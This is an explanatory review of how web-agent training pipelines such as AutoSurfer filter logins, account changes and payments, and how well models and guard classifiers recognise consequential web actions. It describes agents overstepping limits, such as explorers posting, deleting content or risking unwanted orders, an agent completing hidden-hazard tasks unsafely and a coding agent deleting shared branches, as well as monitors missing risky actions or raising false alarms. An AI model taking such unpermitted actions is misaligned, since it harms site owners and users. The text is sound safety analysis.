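Booking a real flight would have required paying for the ticket, so the runs presumably ended at a list of flights or a payment form, or took place on copies of websites. The paper is unclear about this. According to the text, agents carried out the tasks on "the corresponding websites", but the list of training data gives the source as synthetic benchmarks and marks the trajectories as not coming from real websites.

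### MolmoWeb's links and task rules

Gupta and colleagues collected part of MolmoWeb's training data using a method that rarely requires recognising a risky action. They explored 500 popular websites, starting from each home page. A language model read the page's accessibility tree and selected links to other parts of the site, such as product categories. They repeated this to a depth of four to produce a map of each site.

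A simple program then followed paths through the map. It found the next link on the page, scrolled to it if necessary and clicked. It could check whether the click had worked by comparing the address that opened with the expected one. At the end of the path, a language model wrote an instruction that the recorded steps would fulfil. This produced about 16,000 trajectories.

Following a link normally just requests a page, which under web standards shouldn't change anything. Some sites break this rule, for example by using an ordinary link for logging out. But the program follows only links that the model has already chosen as navigation, and it never types anything or submits a form. An agent therefore can't learn to fill in forms from the recordings, which make up only 2% of MolmoWeb's training mixture.

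Other parts of the data needed rules about tasks. The researchers used language models to write some of the tasks for the demonstrations recorded by people, and the two prompts they published rule out tasks that require a login or personal information such as a name, an address or credit card details. Like InSTA's task writer, the model receives only the website's address.

One of these prompts also allows adding to a cart and submitting a form, and it mentions airbnb.com and southwest.com as sites with forms. The forms meant here are searches for a room or a flight, which return a list of results. In effect, the rule depends on what a person would have to type. This test is practical because most sign-ups and first-time purchases ask for personal details, but it would miss a one-click order from an account with a saved card.

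Gupta and colleagues generated some of the agents' tasks differently. They had GPT-4o write tasks for each of the 1,040 combinations of five intents, 13 kinds of website, four levels of difficulty and four levels of ambiguity. The intents include "transactional", which covers purchases and bookings, and "messaging", which includes posting content. Their description of the prompt doesn't mention a ban on logins or payments.

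This is hard to reconcile with Ai2's announcement, which says that MolmoWeb's training included no tasks that require logins or financial transactions. The purchasing tasks may have stopped at the cart, or the agents may have failed at login pages, in which case the model that judged success would have discarded the runs. The paper doesn't say which happened, but only stopping at the cart would have limited what the agents did on websites.

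### Random clicks on live pages

In *Watch and Learn*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) also collected data by acting at random, but their aim was to turn tutorial videos into training data. A video shows how the screen changes but doesn't record what the person clicked, so they trained a model to infer the action between two consecutive screenshots. To train it, they needed many examples in which the action was known.

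Their program opened pages from a 2025 Common Crawl index and recorded about 600,000 actions, with a screenshot before and after each one. About 45% of the actions it sampled were clicks, many aimed at or near visible buttons and links. Another 8% typed text from a list of about 5,000 common English words. A session ended after 15 actions, and the program visited at most 30 pages on any domain.

Song and colleagues discarded addresses that led to a login page or a CAPTCHA. They had better information than InSTA's task writer because their program tried the addresses. They state no rule about payments or submitting forms.

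The program's lack of skill offers some protection. Typing "bridge" into a card field won't buy anything, and 15 random actions will rarely complete a checkout. But the program might still post "bridge" as a comment or vote in a poll with a single click. WebWorld's crawlers have similar protection, but a capable agent does not, because it can fill in every field correctly and place the order.

Excluding login pages from the crawl also did nothing to keep logins out of the videos. The researchers converted 53,125 video tutorials for programs such as Photoshop and Microsoft Office into trajectories. Their filter checks whether a frame is a clear recording of a screen, so a tutorial that begins with someone signing in could pass it.

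### What each method knows when it decides

| Method | What makes the decision | What it has to go on | Stated limits on logins and payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| InSTA tasks | Language model | The domain name | No accounts, and no changes to the web |
| Tasks by Logeswaran and colleagues | Language model | The name of a popular site | No logins or personal data; shopping stops at the cart |
| WebWorld crawlers | Random choice | A list of the page's buttons and fields | None |
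| WebWorld exploring agents | Language model | The current page | Depends on the prompt |
| WebWorld tasks | Language model | An analysis of the website | None described |
| MolmoWeb tasks for people | Language model | The site's address | No logins, personal information or card details |
| MolmoWeb link paths | Language model, then a fixed program | The page's links and their addresses | None stated, but the program only follows links |
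| Crawler by Song and colleagues | Random choice | The page after it loads | Skips login pages |

Choosing websites in advance works best for problems that affect a whole site. For example, it makes sense to exclude a social network that nobody can use without an account. But payments happen on ordinary sites that are also good places to practise searching and comparing products. To reliably prevent purchases, a filter that uses only domain names would have to exclude every site that sells something.

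Choosing tasks is more precise than choosing websites, because a builder can keep a shopping site and leave out purchases. This covers actions that users request, such as buying a kettle or opening an account. It does much less about logging out and pop-ups, which rarely appear in a task list because few users would ask an agent to log out or close an advertisement. An agent can still click "Log out" while looking for something else, and an advertisement can appear whatever the task. To handle these cases, a filter has to look at the actions on the page.

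## How AutoSurfer filters the actions it finds on a page

AutoSurfer, which Microsoft Research published in April 2026, uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 to list the actions a visitor could take on each page and mark each one as allowed or not allowed. Its explorer then carries out the allowed ones. The marking depends on the kind of task, such as a login or a payment, and not on whether anyone could undo the action.

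AutoSurfer's filter has many actions to screen because AutoSurfer tries nearly everything on a site. Faisal and colleagues want to train a model that specialises in a single site, so they try to find every function the site has, whereas InSTA aimed for one task per site. An explorer that looks for every function will eventually come across most of the site's consequential buttons.

### Listing the tasks on a page

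The explorer works through a queue of pages, breadth-first from the home page, and carries what it has learned to later pages. If it has already tried the search box on the home page, it doesn't need to try the same box on every other page.

For each page, GPT-4.1 receives a screenshot with a number on every visible control, a simplified copy of the page's HTML with the same numbers, and a list of the tasks it has already seen. It returns a list of short tasks that a visitor can finish without leaving the page. Each has a title and a sequence of actions, such as filling in a box and pressing Enter.

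The instructions require the model to consider every numbered control, including icons, and to list as many meaningful tasks as it can. A task that involves typing must end with some other action, such as a click. The model therefore can't list "type a title" as a task, and must instead list one that covers the whole form, filling the mandatory fields with realistic text and then pressing the button. This makes for better demonstrations, but it also makes the explorer submit almost any form that gets past the filter.

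### The `is_allowed` rule

Every task in the list has an `is_allowed` flag. The model must set it to false for logging in or out, signing up, creating or changing an account, paying, and using ads, pop-ups, modals or other transient elements. The only exception is viewing an account or profile, which is allowed.

The model must also set the flag to false if the task is already on the list of tasks it has seen, so a false value doesn't by itself show why the model rejected a task. For example, a search box on the tenth page may get a false value only because the explorer already found it on the first. A count of false values would therefore include duplicates as well as the risky actions the filter caught.

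The paper's description of the filter doesn't quite match the prompt. Faisal and colleagues say they exclude tooltips and other basic help elements, but the rule for the flag doesn't include them. A separate instruction excludes help elements only from tasks with several actions. The printed algorithm also has no line that checks the flag. Faisal and colleagues do say that AutoSurfer removes the unwanted tasks, presumably as soon as the model returns its list.

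### An invented forum page

The following example is an illustration, not output from AutoSurfer. Suppose the explorer is logged in to a forum about kitchen equipment. The page has a link for logging in as a different user, a link to the explorer's own profile, a box for changing its email address, a form for writing a post, a search box and a newsletter banner with a close button. If GPT-4.1 follows the rule correctly, it should flag the six tasks like this:

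| Task | `is_allowed` | Reason | Effect on what the site stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in as a different user | False | Login | Starts a new session |
| View profile | True | Viewing an account is allowed | None |
| Change email address | False | Account modification | Replaces the old address |
| Create a post about kettles | True | No rule against posting | Adds a post that other people can read |
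| Search for "kettle" | True | No rule against searching | None that matters |
| Dismiss the newsletter banner | False | Transient element | At most, a record that the visitor closed it |

The filter excludes closing a harmless banner but allows publishing a post, the only one of the six actions that other members would notice. GPT-4.1 is following its prompt here, in which Faisal and colleagues give "Create post" as an example of a good task with several steps. They also give "Add to cart" as an example in a later prompt. The explorer creates its forum on the Reddit copy by opening the list of forums, clicking the button for creating one, filling in a name and a description, and clicking "Create".

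If the explorer now opens the search results and finds the same search box at the top, the correct flag for searching changes to false, even though searching is no riskier than before.

Some tasks are harder to classify because the rule doesn't define "account modification". Subscribing to a forum changes a list that the site keeps for the user's account, but most people wouldn't call that changing their account. Editing a profile biography or switching to dark mode could be classified either way. GPT-4.1 has to interpret the term, and its interpretation may vary between pages.

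### Category or reversibility

A filter could instead classify actions by what they change. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach because its agent backs up and tries another way when its first attempt at a user's task fails, so it needs to know which steps it can undo. The paper distinguishes temporary state, such as the scroll position, from persistent state, such as the site's database and the browser's cookies. It calls actions that change persistent state "destructive". Examples include logging out, deleting items and submitting forms that can't be undone.

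On the forum page, this definition would cover logging in and changing the email address. It would also cover the post, which AutoSurfer's rule allows, and might even cover closing the banner, if that sets a cookie. The definition is broader than irreversibility, since the user can change the email address back.

WebOperator allows destructive actions but puts them off until they seem worthwhile. After taking one, it stops trying to return to earlier pages, which may have changed. It identifies these actions in advance with a rough rule instead of a language model. The rule flags button clicks and presses of the Enter key, unless the button has a label such as "search" or "back", and generally treats links as safe. After acting, WebOperator checks the requests that the browser sent to see whether the action changed anything. Only about 37% of the flagged actions turned out to be destructive.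 The second check helps an agent determine whether it can still go back, but on a live site it would come too late to stop a post.

Filtering actions by category has some advantages over filtering them by reversibility. A login form looks much the same on most websites, but the study behind the taxonomy of mobile app actions found that even trained annotators often disagree about whether an action is reversible. A filter that blocked every lasting change would also keep the explorer from learning to post, which is one of the skills AutoSurfer's builders wanted to teach.

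A category list covers only the actions its writers thought of. AutoSurfer's list suits someone shopping or reading a forum, but one of the sites in its experiments is the administration panel of an online shop, where an explorer can do a lot of damage without logging in, signing up or paying. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the site, gives deleting a scammer's reviews as an example task. The `is_allowed` rule would not stop the explorer from deleting those reviews, changing a product's price or cancelling a customer's order, since none of these is obviously a payment or an account change.

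### Carrying out the tasks

GPT-4.1 also sorts the tasks on each page into fixed and dynamic ones. A fixed task uses part of the page's design, such as the search box. A dynamic task uses one item from a list, such as one of 20 products in search results. AutoSurfer tries to cover all the allowed fixed tasks but only a small sample of the dynamic ones. On a page that lists forums, Faisal and colleagues see no need to open more than two.

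AutoSurfer samples similar actions for efficiency, but this probably limits unwanted changes too. If each of 20 posts has an upvote button, the explorer should press only one or two of the buttons. Sampling doesn't stop the explorer from pressing a single button that performs a drastic action.

The explorer then carries out the tasks one at a time. If a task leads to a new page, that page joins the queue. If a menu seems to have opened instead, GPT-4.1 makes a second list, this time using screenshots from before and after the click and including only tasks that use the newly visible controls.

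The second list matters for logging out because a logout link inside the profile menu is hidden when GPT-4.1 first lists the tasks on the page. Opening the menu is harmless and passes the filter. This reveals the link, which the filter can first reject in the second list. The prompt for this list repeats the rule for `is_allowed` but omits the part about tasks already seen, so a false value here should always mean that the task belongs to an excluded category.

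The ban on modals can also prevent some deletions. If the explorer clicks "Delete" next to a comment, which the rule allows, and the site opens a confirmation modal, GPT-4.1 should reject the confirm button, leaving the comment in place. On a site that deletes comments immediately, the same click would delete the comment. The ban should also keep the explorer from learning to create a forum if the site puts the form for that in a modal.

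### Combining short tasks into longer ones

A short task such as "open the list of forums" is too simple to make good training data. Once the explorer has completed a connected series of short tasks with at least three actions in total, a language model combines them into a longer task. Faisal and colleagues reuse the prompts for this step from *OS-Genesis* (2024), an earlier pipeline that clicked at random and then inferred what a user might have been trying to do.

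The OS-Genesis prompt specifies three types of task: finding information, reaching a particular page, and changing a site's content or settings. It doesn't include AutoSurfer's exclusions, so the model could reintroduce a forbidden task at this point. For example, the explorer is allowed to open the settings page to look at it. Because the prompt includes changing settings, the model might turn those steps into "change the email address on your account". Faisal and colleagues don't describe running the new task through the filter.

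AutoSurfer also checks quality by having a model score each task and its recorded steps from 1 to 5, and it keeps those that score at least 3. The scoring prompt, also from OS-Genesis, has two criteria: whether the steps follow a logical order and whether they complete the task. Risk is not a criterion, so an agent that made a purchase efficiently would deserve a 5.

*OS-Genesis* tests the quality check by comparing a model's scores with those of human annotators on a sample of 100 trajectories. It reports a rank correlation of about 0.8 for web tasks, where 1 would mean that the model and the annotators ranked the trajectories identically. Faisal and colleagues report no such comparison for the `is_allowed` flag.

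### Refinement by a second agent

The recorded steps are often clumsy, so AutoSurfer has a second agent attempt each task from the beginning. This agent comes from SynthAgent, a pipeline that Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adapting Web Agents with Synthetic Supervision*. The agent gets the explorer's steps as hints and can correct the task description as it works. AutoSurfer discards the task if the agent fails or takes more than 30 steps, and otherwise uses the new recording as training data.

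In one of the paper's examples, the task is to view all the comments on a post about a Spider-Man film. Before AutoSurfer came up with this task, it had searched for the post, edited it, commented on it and replied to another comment. The second agent kept only the search because the task didn't require the other actions. The resulting training example shows an agent finding and reading a post, so someone who inspected only the training data would think that the exploration run had changed nothing.

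When a task requires a change to the site, refinement makes that change a second time. For example, the explorer has already created a forum when the second agent attempts "create a new forum", so a successful run leaves the site with two new forums.

The second agent also doesn't seem to have AutoSurfer's list of exclusions. In the version they published, Wang and colleagues instruct it to avoid "redundant/risky actions" and to stop if a task is inappropriate or harmful, but they don't specify which actions are risky. Another of their prompts, for correcting tasks along the way, includes creating a user account with a particular username and password as an ordinary example. Faisal and colleagues may have changed these prompts, but they don't mention doing so or describe a second check for logins, account changes or payments.

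The second agent can scroll, so it can also reach parts of a page that the filter never examined. The explorer doesn't scroll, so GPT-4.1 lists only the controls that are visible when a page opens or that appear when a menu expands. If a long settings page has a "Delete account" button at the bottom, GPT-4.1 may never list it or check whether it's allowed. The second agent could then find the button while working on something else.

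Wang and colleagues later have a model review each finished trajectory, and it can drop a trajectory as unsafe. Faisal and colleagues say only that they use SynthAgent's web agent, so they may not have included this step. Even if they did, dropping a trajectory in which the agent deleted an account would not restore the account.

### One model proposes and judges

GPT-4.1 describes a task and decides whether to allow it in the same response, so misreading what an action does can make both the description and the decision wrong. If the model mistakes a "Continue" button that charges a saved card for one that opens another form, it will probably title the task "go to the next step" and mark it as allowed, so the title and the flag will agree even though both are wrong.

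AutoSurfer has no second model to check the button without seeing the title. Such a model might detect the error from the price beside the button, but it might also make the same mistake, especially if it was another copy of GPT-4.1.

Builders can block some actions in the environment itself, without relying on a model to judge them. In *Toward Autonomous UI Exploration*, Nica, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2025) test explorers on a version of WebArena's code-hosting site. They built in guardrails that keep an explorer from leaving for other websites and from accidentally logging out, even if it misjudges the logout button.

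Faisal and colleagues don't report how many tasks their filter rejected, how many of those rejections were correct, or whether the explorer ever logged itself out. Finding out wouldn't have been difficult, because GPT-4.1 had already produced a flag for every task. The researchers could have had people label a few hundred tasks and compared their labels with the flags. They would also have needed to separate duplicate tasks from tasks in the excluded categories.

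These omissions are easier to excuse because the experiments ran in WebArena, which can be reset with scripts that Zhou and colleagues supply, and because Faisal and colleagues don't present their filter as protection for live sites. But a developer who ran AutoSurfer on a real forum would be using the same filter without being able to reset the site, and the paper doesn't estimate how often the filter would fail.

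### Why the headline result doesn't test the filter

Faisal and colleagues used the recordings to fine-tune Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, and tested it on 194 WebArena tasks. It completed 47 of them (24.23%). The best earlier method, SynthAgent, completed 38 (19.59%) with the same model.

The difference is fairly small for a test of this size. If the two results came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

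$$\sqrt{\frac{0.242 \times 0.758}{194} + \frac{0.196 \times 0.804}{194}} \approx 0.042,$$

or about 4.2 percentage points, and the observed gap is 4.6. Luck could produce a gap like that. Both models attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might give a clearer answer, but the paper doesn't include one.

Even a much larger gap would reveal little about the filter, because the filter is not the only difference between AutoSurfer and SynthAgent. SynthAgent does explore some of the areas that AutoSurfer avoids. It groups the controls on each page by function and tries up to two from each group, and these groups included account management on the shopping site and login and account registration on a map site. The two pipelines also differ in how they explore, how they write tasks and how much help they give the second agent. They may differ in the amount of data as well, since AutoSurfer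 could collect up to 1,000 tasks per site before refinement and SynthAgent collected up to 500. Wang and colleagues found that going from 20 tasks per site to 500 raised their model's success rate from about 10.6% to 20.8%.

The researchers did not compare AutoSurfer with and without the filter, so the filter's effect can't be isolated. They did run this kind of comparison for refinement. On the forum site, a model trained on the unrefined recordings completed 3 of 26 tasks (11.54%), and a model trained on the refined ones completed 9 (34.62%). The sample is small, but it gives some evidence of refinement's effect.

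A success rate also can't show whether the filter prevented unwanted actions on the websites during exploration, because it only measures whether the trained agent can complete tasks. An explorer that placed 50 unwanted orders could produce just as good a model as one that placed none. The filter might even have lowered the score, because WebArena's tasks include managing accounts and making purchases, which the explorer wasn't supposed to practise.

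### From recordings to tools

*AutoTailor* (Cao, Szekeres and Faisal, September 2026), which one of AutoSurfer's developers co-wrote, uses AutoSurfer's method to gather trajectories from WebArena's forum site. A language model then turns each trajectory into a small program. An agent can create a post by running one program with a title and some text, without working out each click.

This produced 1,283 programs for a single forum. Cao and colleagues cut them to 87 by removing duplicates, programs that did too much or too little, and programs that few users would want. They then adjusted the set to suit 106 test tasks, which left 33 programs. They did not consider risk in any of these steps. The prompt for rating how likely people are to want a program gives posting a comment as an example of a task that deserves the top score.

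AutoSurfer's flag is therefore the only filter for logins, account changes and payments that either paper describes. If it misses one of these actions during exploration, the action could become a ready-made tool that a finished agent runs for a user. Cao and colleagues recognise that some web actions are irreversible or sensitive, and suggest that developers inspect, test or formally verify the programs before releasing them. That would be practical for a set of 33 programs, which one person could read in an afternoon.

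## How accurately models recognise consequential actions

Faisal and colleagues published no error rate for AutoSurfer's filter, and Trabucco and colleagues tested InSTA's filter only on domain names. Most of the evidence about individual buttons comes from researchers who want to stop trained agents from doing damage. They collect actions, ask people how risky each one is and check whether a model gives the same answer. An explorer's filter does much the same task, since it also has to predict what a click will do before it happens.

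These studies mostly measure how serious an action is, not whether it belongs to an excluded category, so a model could do well on them and still be bad at spotting logout links.

### How annotators built WebGuard

WebGuard, the dataset of labelled actions from 193 websites, comes closest to the explorer's problem because its actions are from live sites. Zheng and colleagues gave each trained annotator a website and up to an hour to find every action on it that changes something. The annotators marked each action SAFE, LOW or HIGH, and their tool saved a screenshot and the button's details.

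The labels apply to single actions, so one task can involve several levels. Typing a review is SAFE because nobody else can see it yet, but posting it publicly is HIGH. Adding an item to a cart and changing the site's language are LOW. Scheduling a test drive, sending an email and deleting an account are HIGH.

Sometimes an annotator can't tell what a button does without pressing it. Annotators pressed a button only when they needed to settle a label, and they could correct the label afterwards. Three reviewers then checked the labels against the definitions and could return to the page in unclear cases.

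The researchers gave the SAFE label to everything on a page that annotators hadn't recorded, so a model loses marks for flagging a risky button that an annotator overlooked. The researchers also don't report how often two annotators agreed. The totals for the dataset's three labels (1,108 HIGH, 2,284 LOW and 1,564 SAFE) add up to 4,956, which is 17 more than the stated 4,939 actions.

### What models caught in 2025

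Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that reads screenshots, on 1,982 of the actions. They split the rest into four tests, each unfamiliar to the model in a different way. For the test on unfamiliar domains, they excluded all social and entertainment sites from the training data.

The table shows the share of HIGH actions that each model labelled HIGH. The researchers tested the four commercial models without extra training, once with screenshots and once with page code, so some of these models' results are ranges.

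| Test | Actions | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 | Fine-tuned 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little-visited websites | 143 | 64.0% | 24.0–44.0% | 40.0–48.0% | 26.0–31.2% | 86.0% |
| Unfamiliar domains | 1,669 | 55.9–66.3% | 39.0–41.3% | 38.1–40.5% | 32.4–38.7% | 66.8% |
| Unfamiliar websites in familiar domains | 650 | 69.1–79.5% | 47.5–54.5% | 51.2–58.5% | 47.2–50.8% | 90.2% |
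| New actions on familiar websites | 495 | 64.7–78.2% | 41.2–42.0% | 46.2–47.1% | 41.4–42.9% | 83.2% |

Most frontier models of the time caught fewer than 60% of the HIGH actions. GPT-4o-mini caught more, but probably because it rated too many actions HIGH. In the format where it caught the most HIGH actions, it correctly labelled only 6.5% to 22.0% of the LOW actions.

Models that reason at length before answering were usually more accurate overall but tended to miss more HIGH actions. Zheng and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking on all four tests in both formats. Extended thinking raised its accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons and lowered its recall of HIGH actions in six. A builder who chooses a filter by its accuracy could easily pick one that lets more purchases through.

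Fine-tuning helped a great deal. Before fine-tuning, the 7B model caught 14.0% to 22.3% of HIGH actions. A fine-tuned 3B version was less accurate overall but caught at least as many HIGH actions as the 7B model in every test.

The 7B model still missed a third of the HIGH actions on social and entertainment sites, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to differences in how such sites look and work. This is worrying because people often post publicly on social sites, and exclusion lists such as AutoSurfer's don't cover public posting. The result for little-visited sites looks better, but judging by the percentages, this test seems to have had only about 50 HIGH actions, so the true figure could be ten points higher or lower.

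The paper's summary figures don't show this variation. The fine-tuned model's recall of HIGH actions is given as 76% in the abstract and "over 80%" in the introduction. The simple average of the four tests is 81.6%, but this gives the 143 actions from little-visited sites as much weight as the 1,669 from unfamiliar domains.

The paper also doesn't break down the results by type of action. The fine-tuned model correctly labelled 87% to 92% of LOW actions, which include logging out, but its accuracy on logout links alone may have been higher or lower. Its accuracy on payments and on account changes may also have differed from the results for the broader categories that include them.

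### Middle steps and checkout buttons

Zheng and colleagues describe two errors that models often make. One is treating a harmless intermediate step in a serious task as if it were the final submission. In their example, an agent applying for a US passport is about to tick a box that acknowledges the privacy terms. The correct label is SAFE, because the agent can untick the box and hasn't submitted anything, but the model answered LOW. In other cases models rate such steps HIGH. They make this error even though the prompt tells them to ignore the risk of the overall task.

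The other error is judging a button by its label. In the researchers' example, the model rated a "Checkout" button HIGH, apparently because the word sounds like a purchase. The button only opens the next page of a booking, where the user can still go back.

Both examples are false alarms, although the models' bigger problem in the tests was missing HIGH actions. The paper gives no worked example of a miss, but relying on labels could easily cause one, for instance when a "Continue" button charges a saved card. False alarms also matter to an explorer, because if it refuses to click "Checkout", it never sees the page where a shopper chooses a delivery date for the kettle.

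Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, measured a similar reliance on names. They asked models whether to block each of 64 recorded steps, half of them safe, in which an agent was about to use a software tool. They then replaced the tools' names with meaningless ones but kept the descriptions and inputs. This raised Claude Haiku 4.5's block rate by 11.5 percentage points. The model blocked every unsafe step both times, so the increase came entirely from the 32 safe steps, where its block rate rose by about 23 points.

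The same change moved GPT-5.6 Luna by only one point, so the problem varies between models. A builder could check a web filter for this problem by editing a button's text on a saved page and rerunning the filter.

Memorising names can also inflate a filter's test score. Demirkiran and Ernstberger built a simple table that recorded whether each tool was usually safe. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.90 out of 1 on familiar domains but 0.50 on unfamiliar ones. Memorised button labels might help explain why WebGuard's fine-tuned model did worst on unfamiliar domains.

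### An earlier study of phone apps

In *From Interaction to Impact*, the 2024 study behind the taxonomy of mobile app actions, 15 people recorded actions that they wouldn't want an AI to take on its own. Annotators rated the impact of 209 of these recordings as minimal if an agent could go ahead, moderate if they would want to confirm first, and significant if they would want to take over.

The researchers tested five models with four prompt styles. The best combination, GPT-4 with screenshots, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, matched the annotators on 58.4% of the recordings, only modestly better than the 49.3% from answering "moderate" every time. The models also had trouble judging reversibility. GPT-4 matched the annotators at most 55.2% of the time, and the best score from any model was 67.1%.

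When these models misjudged low-impact actions, they often overestimated the impact. GPT-4, for example, rated clearing an empty calculator's history as significant. The researchers suggest that putting their taxonomy in the prompt may have made the models overanalyse an action's effects. WebGuard's models often underestimated impact, so language models are not necessarily cautious by default. The direction of the errors may depend largely on the prompt and on how the researchers define each level.

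### Tests of newer models

The models in both studies are out of date. Researchers tested newer ones in 2026, but with different actions and labels, so those results don't show how a current model would do on WebGuard.

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested how well models could label 324 actions from desktop computer tasks as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe, given the user's instruction and the state of the screen. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the most accurate, with 79.9% of labels correct. Its published precision and F1 score imply that it caught about 70% of the unsafe actions. GPT 5.1 caught about 74% but raised more false alarms, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 48%.

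The hardest actions came from ordinary tasks in which something about the computer made an obvious shortcut unsafe. In one task, the user wants to clear their YouTube history, but the browser's history contains other sites that the agent should leave alone. Whether pressing "Delete" is right depends on which entries the agent has selected. On 58 actions from tasks like this, no system got more than 57% of the labels right.

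In *Beyond Plausible Prediction*, Hu, Cristea and colleagues (2026) had models apply a written policy to web actions, choosing whether to carry out each action, ask the user or block it. Of the 300 actions sampled, 240 were unsafe to carry out without asking. GPT-5.6 would have gone ahead with 11.25% of these unsafe actions, Claude Opus 4.8 with 12.92% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 4.17%. The published scores imply that GPT-5.6 allowed all 60 safe actions, Gemini 59 and Claude 57.

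These misses are much less frequent than those in WebGuard, but the tests aren't equivalent. Hu and colleagues told the models the policy, and many of their unsafe actions involve phishing or suspicious downloads, which may be easier to recognise than a one-click order on a legitimate website. They also caution that the setup differed between companies, so the figures aren't a ranking.

Models seem to do best when they have clear instructions about a narrow type of action. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports how reliably its models ask for confirmation while operating a computer, given a prompt that specifies when to ask. Models from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 scored between 0.98 and 1.00 for financial transactions, and between 0.91 and 0.94 for confirmations in general. This is encouraging for excluding payments, which are easier to define than "high-risk actions". But these models were checking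 their own actions on behalf of a user, so the scores don't measure how well they would screen an explorer's clicks.

Better models won't remove all disagreement about which actions are consequential, because people disagree about the right answers. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools for AI agents into five classes, from actions with no effect to irreversible ones. Sufi then reviewed a sample with the help of an AI model, and 75 of the 148 resulting ratings matched the original class. Most of the others were more severe. Part of the disagreement was over what to count, such as whether an outsider might have seen a change before someone reversed it.

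A single label for "close tab" can be wrong because a filter given only that action can't determine whether a draft will survive. In experiments, researchers typed a draft into a web page, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's restore function. Chromium and Firefox recovered text from a plain text box, but Safari didn't. None of the three recovered unsaved text from a rich editor, the kind with formatting buttons.

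### How misses add up

If an explorer meets $n$ risky actions and the filter's recall is $r$, the expected number of misses is

$$n(1-r).$$

The chance that the filter catches the first risky action is $r$, the chance that it catches the first two is $r \times r$, and so on. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss is therefore

$$1-r^n.$$

A model with 95% recall misses one in 20 risky actions on average, and its chance of missing at least one of 20 is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

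| Recall | Expected misses in 20 risky actions | Chance of at least one | Expected misses in 1,000 risky actions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 64% | 50 | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% | 10 | Nearly 100% |
| 99.9% | 0.02 | 2% | 1 | 63% |

A filter would need a recall of about 99.995% to keep the chance of any miss below 5% over 1,000 risky actions. A builder would have to test the filter on nearly 60,000 risky actions without a single miss to be 95% confident that it had reached this recall, and WebGuard contains only about 1,100 HIGH actions.

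How much this matters depends on the action. Fifty unwanted additions to a cart are a nuisance at most, but the same number of unwanted hotel bookings would be a serious problem for the hotels.

### Why rare risks produce false alarms

Most things an explorer can do on a website are harmless, so even a filter with a low false-alarm rate can flag more harmless actions than risky ones. Suppose 1% of 10,000 actions are risky. A filter with 95% recall catches 95 of the 100 risky ones. If it also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless ones, it raises 495 false alarms. Only 95 of its 590 flags are correct, a precision of about 16%.

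In general, if $p$ is the share of actions that are risky and $f$ is the share of harmless actions that the filter flags,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)f}.$$

About 22% of WebGuard's actions are labelled HIGH because the annotators sought out consequential ones. At that rate, the same filter would have a precision of about 84%. A builder relying on that figure might underestimate how often the filter's flags are wrong in ordinary browsing.

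*From Interaction to Impact* gives a rough idea of how common risky actions are in ordinary data. Its annotators also rated samples from two existing collections of recorded phone tasks, mostly browsing and searching, and found at least moderate impact in 7.80% of the recordings in one and 1.86% in the other. The example filter would have a precision of about 62% at the higher rate and 26% at the lower one. Both impact rates are for whole recordings, so the share of individual clicks with at least moderate impact is probably lower.

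Low precision matters less if the explorer simply skips every flagged action. The filter in the example would then exclude only 5% of the harmless actions, though these probably wouldn't be a random sample. The errors in WebGuard suggest that they would include many actions on checkout pages and long forms, which are useful to practise. Low precision matters much more if a person has to review each flag, because five out of six flagged actions are harmless.

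Anthropic faces this trade-off in Claude Code, its coding agent, where a model-based filter decides which actions can go ahead without the user's approval. The company keeps an internal log of the kinds of incidents it wants to catch, such as a model deleting branches of shared code after misreading an instruction. In August 2026 it made the filter the default on several paid plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

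The blog gu-log (2026) summarises Anthropic's test results from March. The filter's first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones and missed 6.6% of 52 actions in which the agent had overreached. Adding the second stage reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

Combining these figures gives only a rough estimate of what Anthropic gained and lost, because they come from different samples and 52 is a small number. If 1% of actions were risky, the second stage would raise precision from about 10% to 68%, but it would also raise misses from about 7 to 17 per 10,000 actions. That may suit a programmer who would otherwise face constant interruptions. An explorer on live sites has no user to interrupt, so its builders might do better to keep only the first stage and accept the false alarms.

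### When errors are shared

The formula $1-r^n$ assumes that missing one risky action doesn't make the filter more likely to miss another. This is often untrue on the web, because many shops use the same software and have nearly identical buttons. A filter that misreads the one-click order button at one shop will probably misread it at other shops that use the same software.

Shared errors don't change the expected number of misses, but they make misses cluster. In the extreme case, 20 buttons are identical, and a filter with 95% recall either catches them all or misses them all. The chance of at least one miss is then 5%, compared with 64% if errors were independent, but any miss means all 20 are missed. A short trial run would probably show no misses, and the full run might then place an order at every shop.

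Shared errors also weaken the case for adding a second filter. If two filters each miss 5% of risky actions and their errors are independent, $0.05 \times 0.05$, or 0.25%, of risky actions will get past both. If the second filter misses half of what the first one misses, 2.5% will get past both, ten times as many.

Using models from different companies doesn't necessarily solve this. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempt 45 computer tasks that contained hidden hazards, and it completed 17 of them unsafely. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview checked each action in advance, 15 of these failures remained. About five would have remained if Gemini had caught 70% of them, as it did with unsafe actions in the separate test. The researchers conclude that the hazards that mislead agents are also hard for the checking model to recognise.

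Hu and colleagues found a similar overlap between two small models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family. Among the actions that called for asking the user, all those that both models got wrong involved transactions or permissions. In that test, a second model's answer was therefore least useful for the type of action that includes payments.

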